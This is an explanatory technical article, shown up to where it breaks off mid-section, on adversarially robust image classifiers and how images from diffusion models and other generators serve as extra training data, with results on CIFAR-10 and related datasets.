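# Generated images as training data for adversarially robust classifiers, and whether the effect carries over to text

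## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the shortage of data

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It can score very well on ordinary test images and still fail on images that someone has altered slightly to fool it. The field that tries to prevent this is called adversarial robustness. Robust classifiers need far more training data than ordinary ones, and since 2021 researchers have supplied part of this data by sampling images from generative models. Whether generated text can do the same for text classifiers is less settled. Both questions rest on a few definitions and results, most of them from 2017 to 2020.

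An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, though its true label stays the same. For example, a network might label an altered photograph of a frog "truck" when any person would still see a frog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats such errors both as a security problem and as evidence that networks have not learned concepts as firmly as they appear to have.

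### Threat models

Training or testing against "slightly" changed pictures requires a definition of "slightly". The threat model provides one by specifying which changes an attacker may make. For images, it usually allows any valid picture within some distance ε of the original. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this set as $\{z \in \mathcal{D} : d(x, z) \le \varepsilon\}$, where $x$ is the original picture, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid pictures and $d$ is the distance measure.

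The most common choice of $d$ is the l-infinity distance, the largest change to any single number in the picture. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers divide these by 255 before passing them to the network, so budgets are written as fractions. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. But the attacker may change all the numbers at once, each in its own direction, and a picture from CIFAR-10, the field's standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, contains 3,072 numbers.

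The l-2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 0.5 corresponds to 127.5 levels on the 0–255 scale. The attacker can use nearly all of it to change one number by 127 levels, or spread it evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, changing each by about 2.3 levels.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use both budgets for CIFAR-10 and a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. They concede that resistance to such small changes is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient. A rotated or recoloured picture, for example, may look the same to a person and still lie well outside the permitted distance.

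A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to attack the training pictures while training on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

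Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that pictures $x$ and labels $y$ come from, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep even this worst loss small.

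Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of the l-infinity version is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the picture would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, up or down, and the attack moves each number by a fixed amount α. The projection Π then moves any number outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. With these settings, the attack on the earlier red value of 120 might start from a random point in the range, say 117. If the gradient stays positive, the value climbs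 to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, but the projection reduces it to 128. The trainer updates the weights on the attacked picture and computes a new attack the next time the picture is used, because the weights have changed.

Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. It is also only as good as its approximation of the worst-case attack. Mądry and colleagues checked this approximation by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate under attack.

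A widely used variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two kinds. Some inputs it gets wrong anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so near the boundary between two classes that a permitted change pushes them across. The training loss has a term for each:

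$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(X),Y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in \mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)} L(f(X), f(X'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any difference between the output on a clean picture $X$ and the output on its attacked version $X'$, which may lie anywhere in $\mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)$, the set of pictures within distance ε of $X$. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased a small network's robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term doesn't contain the label $Y$, so it can be computed on unlabelled pictures, which became important when researchers looked for more data.

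### Measuring robustness

A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might have succeeded where the one used failed. For years this made published figures unreliable. Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to plain PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice stalls the attack. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also becomes nearly flat when a network is extremely confident, so the computed gradient rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. For one published defence, Croce and Hein got a much lower and more accurate figure from PGD just by dividing the outputs by a constant.

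Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss unaffected by the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes an error. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

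RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. Its organisers rerun AutoAttack at the fixed budgets, and if another attack reduces a classifier's accuracy further, they list that lower figure too. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, act at random or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such designs tend to obstruct the attack without making the classifier more robust. They also mark every entry that used extra training data, because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but notes that it lists no ordinary classifiers for comparison. Even recent robust models have much lower clean accuracy than ordinary classifiers, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

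### Why data runs short

The first clear sign that data might be the bottleneck came from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and found that it classified the training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On test images its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images, although its clean accuracy was around 87%. The network had evidently learned to resist attacks on images it had seen, but much of that resistance did not carry over to new ones.

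To see whether this was a defect of the method, they studied a problem simple enough for proofs. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\theta^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry is about 1 in size, while $\sigma$ is of the order of $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise in each coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal, but the $d$ coordinates together contain enough information to classify $x$ accurately. For ordinary classification, a single labelled example is enough to learn from. If $w = yx$ and each new input is labelled by the sign of its inner product with $w$, then with high probability the error is at most 1%.

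Now let an attacker move every number by up to ε. For ε above a small threshold, the number of examples $n$ that a robust classifier needs obeys

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. For a fixed ε, robust learning thus needs more examples by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

A rough calculation shows where the $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples gives $\hat{w}$, whose entries each contain a signal of about 1 and noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A clean input scores about $d$ in favour of the right class. The attacker shifts every entry of the input by ε against the sign of $\hat{w}$, which lowers the score by about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ while the noise dominates. The attack exploits this noise, which only more examples can average away. The classification stays correct if the score falls by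 less than $d$, so $n$ must exceed roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ because $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$.

The upper bound comes from this averaging classifier. The lower bound is the stronger statement because it covers every possible learning algorithm. With too few examples, none does appreciably better under attack than a coin toss. It is unclear how far these results apply to photographs. The formula's constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. The gap also depends on the data. In a second model, with inputs made of +1s and −1s, Schmidt and colleagues found that linear classifiers again needed many more examples, but that rounding each number to +1 or −1 first removed this need. They proposed the shortage of data as a likely explanation for the results on CIFAR-10 but did not prove it.

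Rice and colleagues added evidence from the training process by showing that adversarially trained networks get worse on test data when training runs long, which ordinary networks seldom do. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept shrinking. This effect, called robust overfitting, also appeared on CIFAR-100, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and on ImageNet, where robust accuracy dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%.

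The finding undercut several years of apparent progress, because plain PGD training, stopped at the right moment, matched the 56.6% robust accuracy that TRADES had reported against the same kind of attack. Larger networks still helped, though they also overfitted. Rice and colleagues tried other remedies, including penalties on large weights and two popular ways of cutting up or blending training images, but only extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone. With 500,000 additional photographs and early stopping, a small network's best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

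### Extra real images

Those photographs came from work that two groups had published independently in May 2019. Labelled pictures are expensive, so both groups asked whether unlabelled ones would do. This seemed plausible because robustness largely requires the output to stay the same under small changes to each picture, which can be enforced without knowing what the picture shows. Both groups also proved that, in the Gaussian problem above, unlabelled examples can fill the gap almost as well as labelled ones.

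Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took extra training data from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32 pictures from internet searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", and used it to pick 50,000 new pictures per class, leaving out any that closely resembled test pictures. They then gave each new picture a pseudo-label using an ordinary, non-robust classifier, and ran adversarial training with a TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 training pictures and the new ones together. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used a similar method on the same source, but filtered the pictures by ranking them according to how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised them.

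| Tested by | Training data | Network depth | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | plus 500,000 | 28 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues | CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Uesato and colleagues | plus 200,000 | 34 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues | plus 500,000 | 34 | 78.3% | 49.0% |
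| Uesato and colleagues | plus 200,000 | 106 | 86.5% | 56.3% |

The TRADES network trained on CIFAR-10 alone has two different robust accuracies here because the groups attacked it differently, and both sets of attacks predate AutoAttack. Comparisons are safe only within one group's rows. Even there, the headline gain of Uesato and colleagues, from 52.6% to 56.3%, came mostly from using a network three times as deep. At equal depth the extra pictures added 0.77 points, and the larger set made the results worse, which they blamed on pictures outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues gained 7 points from a set of the same size and origin. Their stricter filter may explain some of the difference, though the training losses differed too. Rice and colleagues later used Carmon's 500,000 pictures, and their result supports the larger estimate.

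Extra pictures did not improve robustness without adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the same 550,000 pictures and got 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Correct labels mattered much less. When Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 pictures with pseudo-labels to SVHN, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 rose from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% with true labels. Uesato and colleagues corrupted half the labels on their additional pictures and lost less than 10 points.

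This supply ended in the summer of 2020, when MIT took 80 Million Tiny Images offline after a study by the doctoral researcher Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic labels in it (Science Foundation Ireland, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library*, 2020). The collection's creators had taken its search terms automatically from WordNet, a dictionary database that includes slurs. They said the images were too numerous and too small for people to check by eye. MIT asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies (The Next Web, 2020), and the creators said it "will not be put back online" (Silicon Republic, *80m images used to train AI pulled*).

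CIFAR-10 was a lucky case because the pool of pictures it came from was still available. Few tasks have several hundred thousand spare pictures of the right kind, and the 2019 results suggest that the wrong kind can make the classifier worse. Without the pool, only the 50,000 training pictures remain. A generative model trained on them alone can generate any number of new pictures, but all of these derive from data the classifier already has, which raises the question of whether the original training set can supply the extra data.

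## How generated images are added to adversarial training

In 2020 the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained with extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the same design trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A team at DeepMind closed this gap in 2021 with images from a generative model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results in March. The team later split that paper in two, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) extended the half on generated images to more generators, more datasets and up to 100 million images.

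The result surprised many researchers, who had believed that generated images were too alike to train a classifier as well as the originals could. Earlier defences such as Defense-GAN used a generative model when classifying an image, and attackers broke them by taking that model into account. The DeepMind recipe uses the generator only before the robust classifier starts training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no added component for an attacker to get around.

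### The recipe

The first step is to train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 original images. The best results came from using a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), an early kind of diffusion model, as the generative model. It learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. The classifier is trained without attacks. Gowal and colleagues used one with 28 layers that labelled 95.68% of the clean test images correctly.

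The second step is to build the generated dataset. This DDPM produces pictures without labels, so the ordinary classifier gives each one a pseudo-label, as Carmon and colleagues had done for photographs from the web. The standard set had 100,000 pictures per class, or 1 million in total, twenty times the size of the original training set. The team generated and stored them in advance to save time during training. An attacker could easily fool the labelling classifier, but this does little harm because it labels only unattacked pictures. Its labels must be mostly right, which is one of the formal conditions Gowal and colleagues give for the method to work.

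The third step is adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated pictures:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, f_{\text{NR}}(x))\Big]$$

Each half of the formula is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training. The first half uses the original images $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ with their true labels $y$. The second uses images from the generator's distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ and replaces the true label with the pseudo-label $f_{\text{NR}}(x)$, where NR stands for "non-robust". The mixing factor α sets the weight of the original images. (It is not the PGD step size, which is usually also written α.) With α = 1 the formula reduces to adversarial training on the original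 data, and with α = 0 it uses only generated images.

α sets the share of original pictures in each batch, the group of pictures from which the network computes one update of its weights. Rebuffi and colleagues used batches of 1,024 pictures and normally set α to 0.3, so each batch had 307 original pictures and 717 generated ones. Suppose the ordinary classifier has labelled one of the generated pictures "frog". Ten attack steps are used to search within 8/255 of that picture for a version that changes the robust network's output as much as possible. The weight update then makes "frog" more likely for the unaltered picture and brings the outputs for the two versions closer together. The same happens for every other picture in the batch. Every picture counts equally in the average loss, so the originals together have a weight of about 30%, which matches α in the formula.

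This example follows the TRADES loss, which both papers used in their CIFAR-10 experiments instead of the simpler loss in the formula. TRADES makes the method less sensitive to labelling errors because only the term for the unaltered picture uses the pseudo-label.

The mixture also changes how often the network trains on each picture. A run of 400 passes over CIFAR-10 draws 20 million pictures. If all are originals, each comes up 400 times. At α = 0.3, each original comes up about 120 times and each of the million generated pictures about 14 times, so the network has much less opportunity to memorise any one picture. This matters for robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues found that DDPM pictures prevented it, but a million pictures from either of two other generators, each mixed in at its best proportion, did not, so fewer repeats may not be enough by themselves.

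### The 2021 results

Gowal and colleagues tested their classifiers with AutoAttack and a second, similar set of attacks, and reported whichever figure was lower. The table compares classifiers trained with and without DDPM-generated images. The perturbation budget is 8/255 except in the row marked l-2.

| Dataset | Network depth | Generated images | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with |
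|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 1 million | 54.44% | 60.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 1 million | 57.14% | 63.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 100 million | 50.64% | 58.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 100 million | 54.44% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100 million | 57.14% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 (l-2, 128/255) | 70 | 1 million | 74.50% | 78.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70 | 1 million | 30.03% | 33.49% |
| SVHN | 28 | 1 million | 56.83% | 60.90% |

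Adding generated pictures raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 66.10%. Clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered pictures, also rose, from 85.29% to 88.74%. The smallest network in the table, with 18 layers, gained almost as much robust accuracy. With 100 million generated pictures, it was more robust than the 70-layer network trained without them, although the 70-layer network takes about sixteen times as long to train.

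Part of the gain from increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 100 million comes from longer training. The larger runs lasted five times as long, equivalent to 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10. They drew 100 million training examples in total, so each generated image was used at most once on average.

On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the team trained a new DDPM on each dataset's own training images, and robust accuracy rose by 3.46 and 4.07 points, respectively. They also tested TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, where the robust accuracy of a 28-layer network rose from 21.56% to 26.66%. Because the DDPM for this test was trained on the much larger ImageNet, the 5.10-point gain doesn't show how much a generator trained only on the classifier's own training set would help.

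Each real photograph still improved robustness far more than each generated one. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the 28-layer network with the 500,000 pictures that Carmon and colleagues had selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, and measured a robust accuracy of 63.05%. A million generated pictures gave 60.73%, and 100 million gave 63.38%. For the 70-layer network, the real pictures gave 65.88%, and the two generated sets gave 63.58% and 66.10%. Its clean accuracy was higher with the real pictures, at 90.51%. Neither paper reports how many generated pictures, between 1 million and 100 million, would match the real ones. But generating more pictures takes only computing time, and CIFAR-10 researchers had just lost their supply of additional real ones.

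Rebuffi and colleagues had already shown most of this in March. Their paper contains the same results for 1 million DDPM pictures, including the 63.58%. It also combined two existing techniques to get more out of the original data. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the finished classifier. Earlier attempts to improve adversarial training with CutMix-style edits had failed, but with weight averaging, CutMix raised the 70-layer network to 60.07% without any generated pictures.

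Adding CutMix to the generated pictures gave 64.20%. The gains overlap, since the two methods added 2.93 and 6.44 points separately but only 7.06 together. In the 28-layer network, CutMix added no robustness beyond what the generated pictures supplied. In other tests, the combination reached 34.64% on CIFAR-100 and 80.38% under the l-2 budget, both higher than the results in the later paper, which left CutMix out. CutMix also worked with real pictures, reaching 66.56% with the 500,000 from 80 Million Tiny Images. This is slightly more than the 66.10% that Gowal and colleagues later got from 100 million generated pictures.

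These scores were at or near the record in 2021 but are no longer close to it. The network that scored 64.20% now ranks 17th on RobustBench. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69% with a newer generator.

### Samples from a Gaussian fit

Gowal and colleagues hypothesized that extra images help if they are varied and complement the training set, so the gain from diffusion images need not come from their realism alone. Ideally, the extra images would come from the same distribution as the originals without duplicating them. To test this hypothesis, the team built a crude generator whose images clearly do not look like photographs.

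They modeled each CIFAR-10 class separately from its 5,000 training pictures. They used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, to reduce each picture from 3,072 numbers to 200. They then computed the average of each number across the class and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two vary together. These averages and covariances define a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The researchers drew random points from it, converted them back into pictures and clipped any value outside the valid range. The resulting pictures were varied but extremely blurry.

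Adding a million of these blurs, 100,000 per class, raised the 28-layer network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. The best mixture had 80% real data, or 819 real images and 205 blurs in a batch of 1,024. Any share of real data from 50% to 90% helped, while shares below 50% made the network worse.

The gain of 0.93 points is small. Ten networks trained without generated pictures varied by ±0.39 points, and 55.37% came from the best of several mixtures. Results improved over a wide range of proportions, which makes a fluke less likely. If the gain is real, it can't come from new information about what frogs or trucks look like, because the blurs contain only averages and covariances of the training pictures.

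### Four generators compared

Gowal and colleagues then compared the DDPM with three other generators of the time, all four trained only on CIFAR-10. The very deep variational autoencoder (VDVAE) learns to compress pictures into codes and rebuild them, and makes new pictures by decoding random codes. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. Each generator supplied 1 million pictures for training the 28-layer network, and the table gives the robust accuracy at each generator's best mixture.

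FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, is a common measure of how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Inception, an image-recognition network, turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and covariances of these features in the two sets.

| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
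| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

FID is only a rough guide to how useful the images are. BigGAN has a far better FID than the Gaussian blurs, but its images add only 0.6 points more, which is barely more than the variation between training runs. At the top of the range, StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), but its images give lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%). StyleGAN2 images did improve clean accuracy more, by up to 3.45 points compared with 2.05 for the DDPM.

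The comparison isn't perfectly even. For BigGAN and VDVAE, the team generated 5 million pictures and kept the 100,000 in each class that the ordinary classifier scored highest. According to Gowal and colleagues, the DDPM pictures did not go through this filter. But Rebuffi and colleagues describe a filtered DDPM set with an FID of 6.84, and the clean and robust accuracies in the two papers agree to the second decimal. The accuracies probably come from the same trained networks, so it is unclear whether those networks used filtered or unfiltered DDPM pictures. StyleGAN2 has a lower FID than either DDPM set.

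Results differ more between generators when the training data contains no original pictures. A 28-layer network trained only on DDPM pictures had a robust accuracy of 58.43% on the real CIFAR-10 test set, 4 points more than when it was trained on the original pictures the DDPM had learned from. The same network trained only on BigGAN pictures reached 43.34%. When Gowal and colleagues tested each network on new pictures from its own generator, the BigGAN network was about 95% accurate under attack and the DDPM network about 64%. BigGAN's pictures were evidently much easier to classify robustly than real ones, possibly because they were too similar to one another, and learning to classify them prepared the network poorly for real test pictures.

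### Complementarity and coverage

FID can't detect copying, so a generator that reproduced its training pictures would have an almost perfect FID but add nothing new. Gowal and colleagues therefore devised a measure called complementarity. They took 10,000 training pictures, 10,000 test pictures and 10,000 generated ones, ran them through Inception and reduced each picture's features to 100 numbers. For each generated picture, they found the most similar of the other 29,999 and noted which group it came from.

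Ideally, a third of the generated pictures have their nearest neighbour in the training set, a third in the test set, and a third among the other generated pictures. The generator was never given the test pictures, so if its output is as close to them as to the training pictures, it has learned what such pictures look like in general. If it only copied, all the nearest neighbours would be in the training set. If most neighbours are other generated pictures, the output is either far from real pictures or too repetitive.

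A companion measure, coverage, measures the variety of the generated pictures. For each one, the team found the closest test picture, then counted how many different test pictures came up. A generator that kept producing similar pictures would match the same few test pictures, so its coverage would be low. Even real pictures don't reach 100%, because several often share the same closest test picture. The CIFAR-10 training pictures cover 52.27% of the test set.

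| Images examined | Nearest neighbour in training set | In test set | Among themselves | Coverage of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% |
| CutMix | 60.30% | 7.40% | 32.30% | 45.63% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% |
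| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% |

Mixup, a standard technique, blends two training pictures and their labels in random proportions. Its FID is 7.71, better than BigGAN's, but it scores very badly on complementarity. A blend of 90% frog and 10% truck is still almost the same frog, so its nearest neighbour is usually the training picture it came from. An equal blend is further away, but it looks more like a double exposure than like any photograph in the test set. Mixup therefore gives the network altered copies of its training pictures, which may explain why it had done so little for adversarial training.

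Ranking the four generators by complementarity and coverage gives the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, except for VDVAE and BigGAN, whose robust accuracies are too close to separate. The DDPM also ranks above StyleGAN2 on these measures, but not on FID. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training set, since more of its pictures had their nearest neighbour in the training set than in the test set. But the difference is 91 pictures out of 10,000, which could be chance, and it seems a weak explanation for a gap of more than 2.5 points in robust accuracy. They also advise caution, because distance between Inception features is an inaccurate measure of similarity.

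The measure explains CutMix less well. Only 7.40% of CutMix pictures have their nearest neighbour in the test set, half the share for BigGAN. Yet Rebuffi and colleagues got 57.50% from CutMix with the 28-layer network, more than the 55.99% from a million BigGAN pictures. The Gaussian blurs, which have almost no neighbours among real pictures, also helped a little. Complementarity may partly explain why some generated pictures work better than others, but it can't be the only reason.

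*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found an advantage for diffusion models over GANs on several datasets. It attributed the advantage to a different property of diffusion images, which is that a robust classifier cannot reliably tell them from real ones.

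## Why generated images help

A million generated images raised the 28-layer network's robust accuracy by more than 6 points, even though the generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each sample comes from what the generator learned from those images, combined with random numbers, so the samples contain no new observations.

Generated images can help because adversarial training doesn't use all the information in the original images. It trains the network to classify correctly in a small neighbourhood around each training image, but leaves it largely unconstrained between those neighbourhoods. A generator trained on the same images estimates the distribution they came from, and many of its samples fall in these gaps. Whether these samples help depends on how accurate the generator's estimate is there. Researchers have several explanations of what makes a sample useful,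 and these lead to different advice about which images to generate.

### Coverage of the realistic pictures

Gowal and colleagues asked when a classifier trained only on generated pictures, with labels from an ordinary classifier, could match one trained on the real distribution with true labels. They call a picture realistic if the real distribution can produce it, and write the set of such pictures as $\mathcal{X}$. They assume no two realistic pictures with different labels lie within the attacker's budget of each other. They answer with four conditions and two propositions, one for networks of limited capacity and one for an idealised network that can represent any function.

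| Condition | In symbols | Limited capacity | Unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary classifier labels every realistic picture correctly | $f_{\text{NR}}(x) = f^*(x)$ for all $x \in \mathcal{X}$ | assumed | assumed |
| The generator produces realistic pictures exactly as often as the real distribution does | $\hat{\mu}(\mathcal{W}) = \mu(\mathcal{W})$ for all measurable $\mathcal{W} \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ | assumed | – |
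| The generator never produces an adversarial example for the ordinary classifier | $\hat{\mu}(\{x+\delta : f_{\text{NR}}(x+\delta) \neq f_{\text{NR}}(x)\}) = 0$ for $x \in \mathcal{X}$, $\delta \in \mathcal{S}$ | – | assumed |
| The generator has some chance of producing a picture in every region of realistic pictures | $\hat{\mu}(\mathcal{W}) > 0$ for all open $\mathcal{W} \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ | – | assumed |

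Here $f^*$ gives the true label, $\mu$ is probability under the real distribution, and $\hat{\mu}$ is probability under the generator. In each case, the classifier matches the best possible one if the assumed conditions hold.

The proposition for limited capacity is nearly a tautology, because training on generated images is the same problem as training on real ones if the labels and frequencies are both exactly right. The approximate version is the useful one in practice. Under mild assumptions, the distance between the real and generated distributions limits the error rate under attack, so a better generator should give a more robust classifier. This does not explain the Gaussian blurs, which resemble nothing in the real distribution.

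A network with limited capacity can't fit every region well, so it does best on those that appear often in training. With unlimited capacity, it can fit even the rare ones, so the frequencies don't matter as long as every region appears eventually and the labels around a realistic image don't contradict each other. Contradictions should be rare, because random sampling almost never produces an adversarial example. Even strong attacks that can only query a network need thousands of attempts to find one.

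Gowal and colleagues explain the small gain from the blurs by noting that a Gaussian gives some probability to every region. Rebuffi and colleagues had presented the idea more boldly, with only three conditions and under the heading "Randomness is Enough", which became "Randomness might be enough" in the later paper. The added caution seems right. Gowal and colleagues rebuilt each blur from 200 numbers, so the blurs occupy a small part of the 3,072-dimensional space of pictures. They miss most regions of realistic pictures and so, strictly speaking, fail the coverage condition. A 28-layer network also doesn't have unlimited capacity. Blurs did harm when they made up most of a batch, as Gowal and colleagues expected for a network with limited capacity.

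In one test that deliberately broke the conditions, they replaced the ordinary classifier used for labelling, which was 95.68% accurate, with one that was only 74.47% accurate. Trained with a million DDPM images labelled by the weaker classifier, the 28-layer network still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the better labels and 54.44% without generated images. The 70-layer network reached 59.83%, compared with 63.58% with the better labels and 57.14% without generated images. About six times as many labelling errors lowered robust accuracy by less than 4 points, so accurate labels help but are far from necessary.

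The conditions on the generator are harder to test, because nobody knows the real distribution of photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore used BigGAN's pictures in place of real ones. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN pictures and Gaussian blurs, and tested them on 10,000 unseen BigGAN pictures. As the share of blurs fell, networks of every size approached zero error under attack. In another test, they fixed the share of blurs at 99% and varied how many of the ten classes had BigGAN pictures in the remaining 1%, from none to all ten. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes, especially for large networks. With all ten classes present, the 70-layer network was 17.37 points ahead of the 18-layer one.

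The rise in robust accuracy is unsurprising, since a network that has never seen a truck can hardly recognise one. The gap between the networks is more informative, because it supports the prediction that a larger network can tolerate a worse generator, provided that the generator leaves nothing out. But BigGAN is an easy stand-in for real data, since its images are much easier to classify robustly than photographs. Missing whole classes is also a much cruder fault than missing some of the variety within a class, such as some kinds of frog.

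### Closeness to the real distribution

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* contains a bound on how much robustness a classifier can lose when it moves from generated pictures to real ones. The team behind it, mostly from Princeton, measured robustness by distance instead of accuracy:

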